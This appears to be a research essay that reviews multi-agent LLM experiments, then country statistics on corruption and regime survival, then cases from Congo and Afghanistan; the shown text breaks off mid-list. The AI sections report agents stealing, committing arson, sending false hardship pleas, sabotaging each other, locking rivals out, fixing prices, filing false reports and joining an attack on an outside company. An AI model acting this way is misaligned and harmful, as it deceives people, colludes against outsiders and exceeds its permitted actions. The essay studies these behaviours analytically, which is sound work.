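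Structure may still matter a great deal for a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 0% in the socialist version and 60% in the federal one. With only ten runs of each, the true rate could be as high as 31% in the socialist version and anywhere from 26% to 88% in the federal one, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The federal version also had more agents (28 rather than 23), and so more opportunities for misconduct regardless of its rules.

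The counting method may exaggerate all the rates, because a run counts as corrupt if the judge flags even one segment as serious corruption. The table covers 180 runs, or about 156 segments per run if all the segments came from those runs. At that length, if the judge wrongly flagged 1 segment in 200, more than half of all honest runs would count as corrupt. People who checked 200 segments agreed with 82% of the judge's positive findings, and the judge missed about a quarter of the cases they identified, but these figures describe single segments rather than whole runs.

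It is also unclear who committed some of the offences. One of the judge's model examples of bribery describes fuel syndicates paying off transport officers. If a ministry reported such a scheme to stop it, the judge might still count the bribery against the government. The study is therefore better evidence that AI officials sometimes break rules in these simulations than of how often they would do so in office.

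### More capable models

A more capable agent should be better at working out that looting a shared resource is a mistake. Borah tested this by asking six of the models about the game when they were not playing it. When asked which strategy would earn more over several rounds, all six chose the sustainable one over immediate plunder at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also gave a correct sustainable harvest every time, but it emptied the pool almost immediately when it was king. The models had much of the relevant knowledge but often did not use it, so step 2 of the argument can be true without leading to restraint.

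Newer or larger models did not consistently behave better. GPT-5 did much worse as king than the older GPT-4o. Among the Qwen models in the government simulation, the average rate of core corruption rose with model size from 60% to 80% to 100%, then fell to 93% for the largest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than any of these, had the lowest rate. Borah also cites an experiment in which models built for extended reasoning avoided costly punishment and free-rode more than others.

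Developers have since replaced most of these models, and their successors may be better at acting on what they know. Foresight would have stopped Luna's leaders from selling leniency at a loss and GPT-4o-mini's kings from destroying a pool that could have kept paying them. But it would not have stopped GPT-4o's king from taking what was left in the final round, because that was the most profitable move.

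## Experiments with AI agents that share a world

The kings and leaders in those games had only a few possible moves, and the researchers decided in advance who would hold power. Other researchers have put groups of agents into a shared town, market or codebase and given them much more freedom. In some of these worlds the agents can die, so those experiments are also relevant to step 1, the claim that systems that tolerate predation tend to fail.

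### A town with laws and no police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent had a job, a memory and more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and arson. Agents constantly lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which an agent could win in a vote, receive as a gift or steal. The rules banned violence, theft, arson and deception. Agents could pass new laws or penalise one another with 70% of the vote, but nothing else enforced the rules, and complaints at the police station had no effect.

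The researchers ran the town with four different models and then with a mixture of all four, keeping the jobs and rules the same:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |
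| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until everyone had died | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | 0 |

The Claude and Grok towns fit step 1, but the other two single-model towns contradict it. Gemini's agents robbed and attacked one another for 15 days and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes and all died. Even the Grok town is doubtful support. All its agents died within four days, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, concluded from the published logs that the deaths apparently came from lack of energy rather than from crime. The survival of Gemini's agents, however, is only weak evidence against step 1, because crime could do little lasting damage in this town, where a burning building reopened after four hours.

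The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed fraud. Agents there told their neighbours that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, when the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. There were fewer schemes than messages, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five messages. Taking credits this way is a mild form of predation, and a count of violent crimes would not include it.

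Agents often offered corrupt deals but rarely completed them. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and 5 offers of bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades, one of which the recipient refunded, and no completed bribes. Some deals failed because an agent returned the money. Others failed because the agents could not trust each other to keep a bargain, as when the promised payment never arrived or the bribed agent voted the other way.

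In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. One of them, Flora, twice burned down both the library and the home of a Claude agent called Kade. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were the only crimes a Claude agent committed in any of the towns. Kade punished a predator, as step 5 of the argument predicts, but it broke the law to do so and did not stop the fires.

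Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, down from 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. Job assignments may also explain part of the drop, because Grok agents held only three of the ten jobs in the mixed town. Another model played Anchor, the "conflict mediator", whose instructions call for physical confrontations.

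### Preventing crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of the town and added enforcement. They ran it 79 times in four studies, for two or three simulated days each. Every agent used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because the original Grok town had been violent. Two of the three researchers designed CoordX, the record-keeping protocol they were testing, and all three designed its system of rules. To limit this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

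They compared two ways to control crime. With prevention, the software refused any attempt to punch, threaten, steal or burn. With penalties, a crime went ahead, but a victim or witness could report it, and the software penalised the offender if the report was proven. In one version, the chance of proof matched Australian police statistics. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain. The second study also raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. These are its totals over five runs of each kind:

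| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Penalties, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Penalties, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 |

No crimes occurred in any run with prevention, because the software blocked every forbidden action. But agents could still die from other causes. In one of the first study's three towns with full prevention, seven of the ten agents died because they ran out of energy.

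Penalties did not reduce the total number of crimes, mainly because Anchor committed about 90% of them. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when penalties were possible, and fewest when proof was certain. This could be chance, since there were only five runs of each kind, but it suggests penalties may work on agents that are not especially inclined to conflict.

Agents in the second study rarely reported crimes because they had to walk to the police station to do so. The third study let agents report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes. After half of all penalised offences, the same agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them, much as students in Athens and Muscat took revenge on people who had probably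 punished them.

Penalties may have failed in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study simply because agents could still expect to gain more from crime than they lost. The researchers instead conclude that penalties cannot replace prevention. By their figures, threatening another agent earned 80 points of influence, and an offender lost 210 points if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected loss was about 69 points. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain. Even then, Anchor might have continued, since it had been instructed to create conflict and its reasoning shows that it saw being reported as more conflict. The study therefore provides little evidence of how an agent without such instructions would respond to adequate penalties.

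According to Step 4, penalties are the best way for a powerful agent to preserve its system. In these towns, whoever controlled the software could do better by making the crime impossible. People could use this method against a powerful agent only if they still controlled the systems it acted through.

### When the enforcer cheats

In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, and the one that included Anchor hosted the platform. In five runs with an honest host, no crimes occurred. In five other runs, the researchers programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organisations. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, by contrast, AI leaders were lenient with members who paid them, without being programmed to be.

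The cheating host allowed 71 crimes, all committed by Anchor. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about its agents but upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which penalised an innocent agent. Its favouritism did not protect its own organisation, which included 39 of Anchor's victims.

The other agents did little to resist. None proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, and they tried to retaliate about as rarely as under the honest host. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although the host had upheld none. But their instructions still told them that the record would prove any crime they reported, and they had only two days to find out that this was false. People given the same false assurance might also have kept complaining.

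The researchers then gave each organisation its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it, and a report needed confirmation from an organisation other than the accused's. The same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. This follows from the design, and the agents had no way to attack the protocol itself. The arrangement also works only if the other organisations can block the host's actions. If the host were a powerful agent that could act without their approval, their copies of the record would show what it did but would not stop it.

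### Truces and cartels

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which the company's own models had no enforcer. In one, three copies of a model shared a computer that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew about the others. Each could shut the others out of the computer.

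Every model tested assumed that the others were obstructing it and began to sabotage their work. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their code as someone else's. Over 120 runs per model, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

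In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out and later let them back in. Narrow self-interest does not easily explain this, because the agent had already won and letting the others back in put its own assignment at risk. These runs give some hope that a strong agent might give up an advantage it had seized, but they also show that it may seize one in the first place. The agents were copies of one model working for the same company, and they could expect a person to look at the result, so a truce between systems from rival companies might be harder to reach.

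Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a speed contest between the three languages. The losers accepted the result, and the contest avoided further sabotage. But the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had the most to gain and helped write the rules. It proposed measures that would favour Rust and reminded itself not to look as though it was choosing them for that reason.

Peace among powerful AI agents would not by itself protect people from them, because agents that can settle their differences can also combine against outsiders. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny. Buyers had no cheaper seller to turn to, so a coalition like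 this would defeat Thompson's hope that rival AIs would provide protection.

### Keeping exploiters out

A cooperative group can be easy to exploit. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a four-player game in which each agent either harvests apples or does the unrewarded cleaning that keeps the apples growing. A single deceptive agent can therefore benefit from the work of three cooperative ones for as long as they keep cleaning.

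Imitation can spread exploitative strategies. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let populations of strategies written by language models evolve by copying whichever strategies earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up worse off. The models of punishment described earlier predict the same result for groups that cannot penalise free riders.

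Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would choose to live under penalties. They adapted Gürerk's experiment with a choice between two groups, only one of which had sanctions. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, without instructions to maximise anything. The table shows four of the nine models and settings, with Gürerk's human players for comparison:

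| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (last round) | 18.3 (in that group) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally contributed less. One of them, o1-mini, mostly avoided the group with sanctions and wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. It earned 39.8 tokens a round, about what everyone gets when nobody contributes, while Llama earned 46.8. However, the reasoning model o3-mini, at its medium setting, always joined the group with sanctions.

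The experiment does not show that the cooperative models could resist an exploiter. Llama and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, and they rarely had a reason to, since every player was a copy of the same cooperative model. The experiment is also from early 2025, and most settings had only five runs.

*CoopEval* (2026) also found that stronger reasoning did not make agents more cooperative, though contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play could help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that capability did not predict cooperation across eight models, even when agents were told to help and lost nothing by helping. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment therefore does not hold for more capable models in general.

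An exploiter can also use the penalties against honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, mixed equal numbers of well-behaved and badly behaved agents in three settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. They made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad medical advice or insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave in unrelated tasks. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest system a single report removed the accused agent.

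In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors, although nobody had trained them to. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt explain that a marketer benefits when any competitor is removed, whereas overfishing damages the stock that the other agents depend on.

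This is an example of AI agents acting on what Olson called an encompassing interest, and it is better evidence for the optimists than any of the simulated towns. Badly behaved agents policed others fairly accurately when they had a stake in what the offenders were destroying, but used the same powers to attack honest competitors when they had no such stake. The good behaviour was also fragile. When the researchers instead created bad agents by telling them to win at all costs, those agents filed false reports even in the fishery and removed most of the population within three rounds.

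Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable remedy gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If v of its reports have proved valid and f false, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent scores 2/3, and the system investigates an accused agent once the scores of its accusers add up to at least that much. Suppose an agent has made ten valid and ten false reports. If both kinds counted equally, it would score 12/23, or 0.52, and two more reports would trigger an investigation. With escalating penalties and k = 3, it scores 12/178, or about 0.07, and would need ten. An agent therefore can't keep its influence by mixing honest reports with false ones.

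This system ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. A harsher system, which removed any agent whose report failed a check, did worse than random removal in one combination, partly because honest agents made mistakes. All of these systems assume that the platform that keeps the scores and removes agents is honest, so they protect against lying informants but not against a corrupt platform.

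Even a team without exploiters can fail to act on offences. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of safety-trained agents and found that responsibility diffused among them, as it does among bystanders who each expect somebody else to help. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and ignored or deflected problems more often. Group discussion did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. The finding weakens step 5 for a powerful agent that is a group acting as one, because every member might recognise corruption but leave the others to act on it.

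### From simulated towns to real agents

Runs with the same setup can produce very different results. In the second CoordX study, the five towns with certain proof had 123, 89, 33, 13 and 2 crimes, so a single run could have suggested either that enforcement had failed or that it had nearly succeeded. Akkil and colleagues published figures for only one run per town. They say that repeated runs ended in broadly the same way, but in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' first study, none of the three Grok towns without enforcement lost all of its agents. That study used a newer Grok model and a different economy, so the earlier Grok collapse may have depended on either.

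Differences between models are often even larger, and they do not follow one scale from good to bad. The Claude town had the least violence and the most fraud. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier game in which Claude agents punished sparingly and came out slightly ahead, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment it reviews, researchers told agents to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and those who punished cheating were themselves punished.

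Current models also differ in which customs they adopt. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) asked agents to divide points between their own group and another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 split them evenly at first, but after seeing a record of its companions' choices, it favoured whichever group they had favoured. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but not favouritism towards its own. An agent like Sonnet might sustain whichever custom it found in an office, whether honesty or corruption.

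The games may also measure the wrong thing. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that models have probably read about public-goods games, and that experimenters usually tell them what counts as winning. A real purchasing agent might be told to "get a good deal" while also being helpful to the supplier, with no score for either. Its view of what is fair would then depend on its training and instructions, which a table of payoffs doesn't show. The towns avoid some of this problem, but their agents know the world is invented and may see a punch as a move in a game.

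Evidence from outside such games is scarce. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a security evaluation with some safeguards relaxed, found one another through a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents active there joined an attack on an outside company's systems, and the attack continued until people noticed.

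## Country statistics on corruption and the survival of governments

Step 1 of the argument is that systems which tolerate corruption or predation tend to fail. That claim is about years and decades, and the simulated towns lasted 15 days at most, so the records of real governments are a better test. Political scientists have compared more than a hundred countries to see whether the more corrupt ones lose their leaders, institutions or peace sooner.

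### Measuring corruption and survival

Nobody can count bribes directly, because the people who pay and take them hide them, so most researchers use ratings. For the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial service, experts score each country's corruption from 0 to 6. They consider ordinary bribes but give more weight to patronage, nepotism, secret party funding and close ties between politicians and business. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index combines several such sources.

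*Buying Peace?* (Fjelde, 2009) notes that different corruption ratings agree closely with each other and with opinion polls. This is only partly reassuring, because raters who read the same news can make the same mistakes. An expert may also rate a country as more corrupt after its government gets into trouble, which would make corruption look like the cause of the trouble. *Varieties of corruption* (Hajnal et al., 2025) argues that a single number hides the differences between kinds of corruption. A country where clerks take small bribes could get the same score as one where the president's family owns the ports.

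Researchers also measure survival in several ways. Some count the years a leader stays in office, some count the years until a country's political institutions change, and others record coups and civil wars. The same event can count differently under these measures. When a president loses an election and leaves office, the leader has fallen from power but the regime has survived. Datasets of regime change also differ widely in which events they include.

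The hardest problem is working out whether corruption causes rebellion. A government that can't pay its customs officers will probably have a lot of bribery, and if it can't pay its soldiers either, rebels will find it easier to fight. Corruption and rebellion would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Researchers usually compare each year's events with the previous year's corruption score, and adjust for income and population. That stops a war from raising the score used to predict it, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline that causes both the corruption and the war.

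Causation can also run from stability to corruption. Campante, Chor and Do find a U-shaped relationship, with corruption highest where incumbents are either very insecure or very secure. An insecure incumbent has little time in office and so steals what it can quickly, much like Olson's roving bandit. A secure one can sell favours that take years to yield a profit, such as a mining concession, because the buyer expects the seller to stay in power. A corrupt regime that has lasted for decades may therefore be corrupt because it is secure. Insecurity may also explain why short-lived autocracies tend to be more corrupt, a finding by Chang and Golden that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) summarises in its teaching material.

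### Corrupt autocracies that last

In *Political Corruption and Institutional Stability*, Fjelde and Hegre (2014) tried to estimate both how corruption affects political institutions and how institutions affect corruption. They used data on 133 countries from 1985 to 2008 and distinguished democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes, which mix features of the two. Their statistical model estimates a country's chances of moving from one condition to another over time.

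Small differences in a regime's yearly chance of changing greatly affect how long it lasts. A regime with a 5% chance of changing each year would last 20 years on average, while one with a 4% chance would last 25.

Fjelde and Hegre found that corrupt autocracies and hybrid regimes were more stable than cleaner ones, whereas cleaner democracies were more stable than corrupt ones. They argue that an autocrat can give a rival a ministry, along with the bribes it brings in, instead of conceding free elections, while voters in a democracy can remove politicians who do this. Autocratic institutions also protect corruption from reform, so each helps the other last.

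This is the most direct evidence against step 1, but "stable" here means that the institutions did not change, so a clean autocracy that becomes a democracy counts as unstable. Corrupt autocracies are more stable partly because they resist democratization, so the result doesn't show that clean autocracies fall into disorder. It still counts against the five-step argument, in which an agent opposes corruption to keep its own system going, because an autocrat who gives way to an elected government has failed to do so.

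The period also includes the end of the Cold War, when many autocracies lost foreign support for reasons unrelated to corruption. Even a model that allows corruption and government survival to affect each other can omit a third cause, such as an unusually skilful ruling party that tolerates corruption and stays in power.

The hopeful result for democracies may not apply to poor ones. In *Democracy Depraved* (2007), an earlier paper on the same question, Fjelde and Hegre found that democracy reduced corruption in high-income countries but not in low- and middle-income ones. So a poor democracy could stay corrupt, and less stable, for a long time.

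### Why paying a few supporters can work

Selectorate theory explains why corruption might help an autocrat and harm an elected leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set it out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

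Suppose a leader has 100 coins to spend each year. Spending them on roads gives every citizen a benefit worth 1 coin. A leader who needs the support of only ten people does better by paying them 10 coins each. A leader who needs the support of 1,000 people could pay each of them only a tenth of a coin, and so does better by building roads.

A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also cheap to keep loyal. Suppose a challenger offers to divide the whole 100 coins among ten backers in the first year. After that, the challenger can replace them with any other members of the selectorate. Let q be a backer's chance of a place in the later coalition, and assume everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. If later coalition members get the same yearly payment p that the current leader offers, a supporter stays loyal when 10p ≥ 10 + 9qp, or

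p ≥ 10 / (10 − 9q).

| Size of selectorate | Chance of a place later, q | Payment each supporter needs | Coins the leader keeps, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.0 | 90 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.8 | 82 |
| 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 0 |

In the first row, a supporter who changes sides will probably never be paid again. The leader can therefore buy loyalty with a tenth of the budget and keep the rest.

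The figure that people most often quote in the theory's favour is that autocrats stay in power roughly twice as long as democratic leaders. It appears in a review on the Independent Institute's website of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book that developed the theory. But elections and term limits exist to remove leaders, and a democracy may change its president every four years for two centuries, so the figure reveals much about leaders' careers but very little about how long their systems last.

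Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the statistical method used in *The Logic of Political Survival* suffers from omitted-variable bias. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, which differ from autocracies in many other ways, such as having a free press, and the method can attribute the effects of those differences to coalition size. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson question the theory's use for autocracies. Where no formal rules govern how power changes hands, it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate. In a military dictatorship, it might be all the officers, a few generals or the dictator's relatives. The theory remains a good account of why corruption can help leaders stay in power, but its central quantity is hardest to measure in these regimes, where it matters most.

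### Protests against corrupt rulers

The theory largely leaves out people outside the coalition, but they sometimes bring down a ruler. Carothers (2021) argues in *The Autocrat's Corruption Dilemma* that corruption wins an autocrat supporters but angers everyone else. Carothers used a database of mass protests, supplemented with news reports, to identify 77 corruption-related protests against autocracies that began between 2000 and 2019. Eight autocrats lost power after such protests, while seven fell to coups in the same period.

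These figures show that corruption can be dangerous for a ruler, but not that corrupt rulers fall more often than honest ones, because Carothers did not compare the two. A protest counted if the database's short description listed corruption as one reason for it, and most of the movements that succeeded also had economic or political grievances. The rulers who fell did not always run the most corrupt governments. Carothers thinks the risk depends more on how much corruption the public will tolerate, whether the ruler can pose convincingly as a reformer, and whether semi-competitive elections give angry citizens a way to act.

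The last of these seems to conflict with Fjelde and Hegre, who found that corrupt hybrid regimes were the stable ones. Both could be right, since voters can remove a leader but keep the institutions. Conditions may also have changed after 2008, when Fjelde and Hegre's data end, since corruption-related protests became more common in the 2010s. But other kinds of protest did too, so corruption may not have become any more dangerous than other grievances.

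### Corruption and civil war

The strongest statistical support for step 1 comes from research on armed conflict. Fjelde's study, mentioned earlier, covered 123 countries from 1985 to 1999, a period with 67 outbreaks of conflict that killed at least 25 people in a year. With other factors at their averages, the yearly risk of an outbreak was 1.2% for a country at the 5th percentile of corruption and 4% for one at the 95th. If those risks stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one outbreak would be about 21% in the cleaner country and 56% in the more corrupt one.

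The estimate already adjusts for income per head, so poverty alone does not explain the rise. When Fjelde added corruption to the model, the apparent effect of income shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Fjelde concludes that corruption explains part of the link between poverty and conflict. The evidence for corruption's effect was weaker for wars that killed at least 1,000 people, of which only 22 broke out.

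In Fjelde's estimates, the effect of corruption on conflict depends on oil. Each extra point of corruption on the 0-to-6 scale raises the odds of conflict by about 30% in a country without oil. In a country that produces 0.3 barrels per person per day, each extra point lowers the odds by about 23%. The effect changes direction at roughly 0.15 barrels. Fjelde argues that oil money lets a government buy off officers, ethnic leaders and politicians who could otherwise organise a rebellion. The finding held after adjusting for region and political repression, although many of the countries it is based on are in the Gulf.

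Fjelde found that more oil generally meant more conflict, except at the highest levels of corruption. The idea that bribes keep the peace for as long as somebody can afford them explains this pattern better than Olson's reasoning about time horizons does. When the price of a country's main export collapses, or a foreign patron stops paying, supporters lose their reason to be loyal.

*Buying War Not Peace* (Neudorfer and Theuerkauf, 2014) disputes the idea that corruption can pacify a country. Using data on 87 to 121 countries a year from 1984 to 2007, Neudorfer and Theuerkauf found that corruption raised the risk of ethnic civil war. They argue that it distorts political decisions and creates grievances among the groups that lose out. *Sins of Omission and Commission* (Fjelde, 2009) similarly found that patronage in Nigeria, an oil producer, could lead to violence between groups. A government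 can pay to avoid attacks on itself while its citizens still fight one another over who gets the money.

This evidence is easier to reconcile with the longer survival of corrupt autocracies than it may seem, because most governments survive a conflict that kills 25 people in a year.

### Why reforms fail where everyone expects corruption

An autocrat who fears protests or rebellion has a reason to reduce corruption. In *Taking Authoritarian Anti-Corruption Reform Seriously*, Carothers counts at least 25 substantial efforts by authoritarian regimes in recent decades, of which nine succeeded. Some strong rulers do punish corruption, as step 5 predicts, but most of these efforts failed.

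Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell offered an explanation in 2013, drawing on interviews in Kenya and Uganda. Most reformers assume that somebody at the top is honest and only lacks information about dishonest subordinates, so they prescribe more monitoring and heavier penalties. But where corruption is the normal way to get things done, the people who would do the monitoring also take bribes, and a new anti-corruption agency gives them another place to do it.

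They call this a collective-action problem, like the public-goods game. Most people they interviewed condemned corruption. But a nurse who refuses to pay for a promotion loses it to a colleague who pays, and the hospital stays just as corrupt. People's expectations of one another have to change, and raising the legal penalty may not change them if everyone assumes that the inspector can be bribed.

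The argument explains well why corruption persists, but it makes success look almost impossible, even though nine of the efforts Carothers counted succeeded. *Informal governance and corruption*, from the anti-corruption research programme GI ACE, suggests how reform can succeed. It attributes the survival of corruption to informal networks that distribute public resources and often have more effect than the formal rules. In the two relative successes it examines, Georgia and Rwanda, the reforming leaders did not depend on those networks. An honest leader who owes power to a corrupt coalition is in a much weaker position than they were.

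### Poor performance without collapse

Poorer countries tend to be more corrupt. *The Transition of Corruption* (Paldam 2019) reports a correlation of about 0.75 between honesty and income across countries, so each statistically accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. But honesty is negatively correlated with the rate of growth, probably in part because poor countries can grow quickly by adopting technology that rich ones already have. Paldam finds that the short-run and long-run patterns conflict for about a dozen years, and that countries become honest relatively late in their development, through changes in their institutions.

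That order of events weakens Hall's argument that the wealth of law-abiding countries shows honesty is advantageous. Corruption can still slow growth, and Fjelde cites research in which it does so by diverting money from its most productive uses. The statistics are evidence that corruption harms the economy, but how much is uncertain.

Hybrid regimes are a good test of whether poor performance leads to collapse. Campos (2026) argues in *The Political U* that they do worse economically than either democracies or autocracies, and preliminary comparisons of income per head fit that pattern. One would also expect them to be short-lived. According to *Institutional Inconsistency and Political Instability*, which models how long regimes lasted between 1800 and 2000, elites in a full democracy or a full autocracy gain by preserving its institutions, while elites in a hybrid have no such incentive.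 Corruption may give them one, because elites who get their money from the existing regime have a reason to defend it however badly it serves everybody else. That would explain why Fjelde and Hegre found that the corrupt hybrids lasted longer.

Corruption therefore predicts poor performance more reliably than it predicts collapse. In democracies, it is associated with both. In autocracies and hybrid regimes, it raises the risk of protest and, where there is little oil, of armed conflict, but on average institutions last longer where corruption is higher. An agent that learned from these statistics and wanted only to preserve an autocracy could reasonably tolerate corruption among the supporters it needed and suppress it elsewhere.

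## Historical cases and natural experiments

Eastern Congo offers something closer to an experiment than country statistics, which compare places that differ in many ways at once. Armed groups in the region have robbed, taxed and protected villages since the 1990s, and world prices for the local minerals have sometimes jumped for reasons unrelated to Congo. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two of these jumps to test Olson's theory of the stationary bandit, who settles among his victims and taxes them.

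### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The first jump was in coltan, an ore used in electronics. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, and companies that process coltan rushed to buy it. The price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The second jump was in gold, which investors wanted as a safe asset. Its price rose sharply after 2006, and by 2012 it was as much as six times its earlier level.

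Miners can hide gold more easily than coltan. A coltan miner produces about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out on foot in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so whoever controls the path can tax it. A gold miner produces 1 to 10 grams a day, which he can conceal or even swallow.

Ten surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. With help from elders and people who worked in mining, they reconstructed what armed groups had done there and at 411 nearby mines each year from 1995 to 2013. When the price of coltan rose, groups first fought over it. The share of coltan areas that came under attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. The winners then settled at the mines, taxed the ore and guarded the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out.

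When the price of gold rose, groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, which were on average a ten-hour walk from the mines. They sold work permits at the mines and taxed the village food markets. Doubling a mineral's price raised an index of taxation, control and protection by 0.16 standard deviations at coltan mines and by 0.33 in gold villages. These effects are modest, and the data come from people's memories of events up to 20 years earlier, but the results fit Olson's account because the groups settled where they could expect a regular income.

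The groups also punished some offences. One of them, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults in 2017. It punished theft and sexual offences, as we would expect from step 5 of the argument. It also punished tax evasion and spying, which threatened the group itself.

Settling down did not always make a group good for the village. The table covers 615 periods in which one group controlled a village:

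| Type of group | Share of periods | Periods in which villagers saw the group as legitimate | Years in which it ran a tax office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% | 47% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% | 68% |
| Congolese army units acting on their own account | 26% | 69% | 16% |
| Groups with outside ties | 37% | 17% | 68% |

Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Compared with villages that no group controlled, welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under army units. Groups with outside ties, such as those representing foreign ethnic interests, brought no measurable benefit, although they also taxed and guarded villages. A comparison based on which groups left under a 2003 peace deal gave the same pattern for militias and outside groups. So a stake in a village's income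 was not enough by itself to make a group improve welfare there. Sánchez de la Sierra explains the difference with a model in which some groups also care about the people they rule.

High coltan prices also led groups to close tax offices and courts in the villages near coltan mines. Once they could tax ore on the road, they relied less on what the villagers earned.

Olson's other prediction is that a bandit who expects to lose his territory will plunder it. *On the Ends of the State*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tested this using a military operation that left rebels unable to keep taxing certain villages. The rebels then plundered people they had previously preferred to tax. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, they did not turn to plunder, but the deals damaged the government's legitimacy.

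### The fall of the Afghan government

The Afghan government collapsed in less than four months in 2021, after nearly twenty years of American support. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US agency that audited the spending, investigated the causes. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) names six:

- The Afghan government did not believe that the United States would really leave.
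- The United States negotiated with the Taliban without it.
- It insisted that the Taliban join the existing republic.
- The Taliban refused to compromise.
- President Ashraf Ghani governed through a small circle of loyalists.
- The state was too centralised, corrupt throughout and never widely accepted as legitimate.

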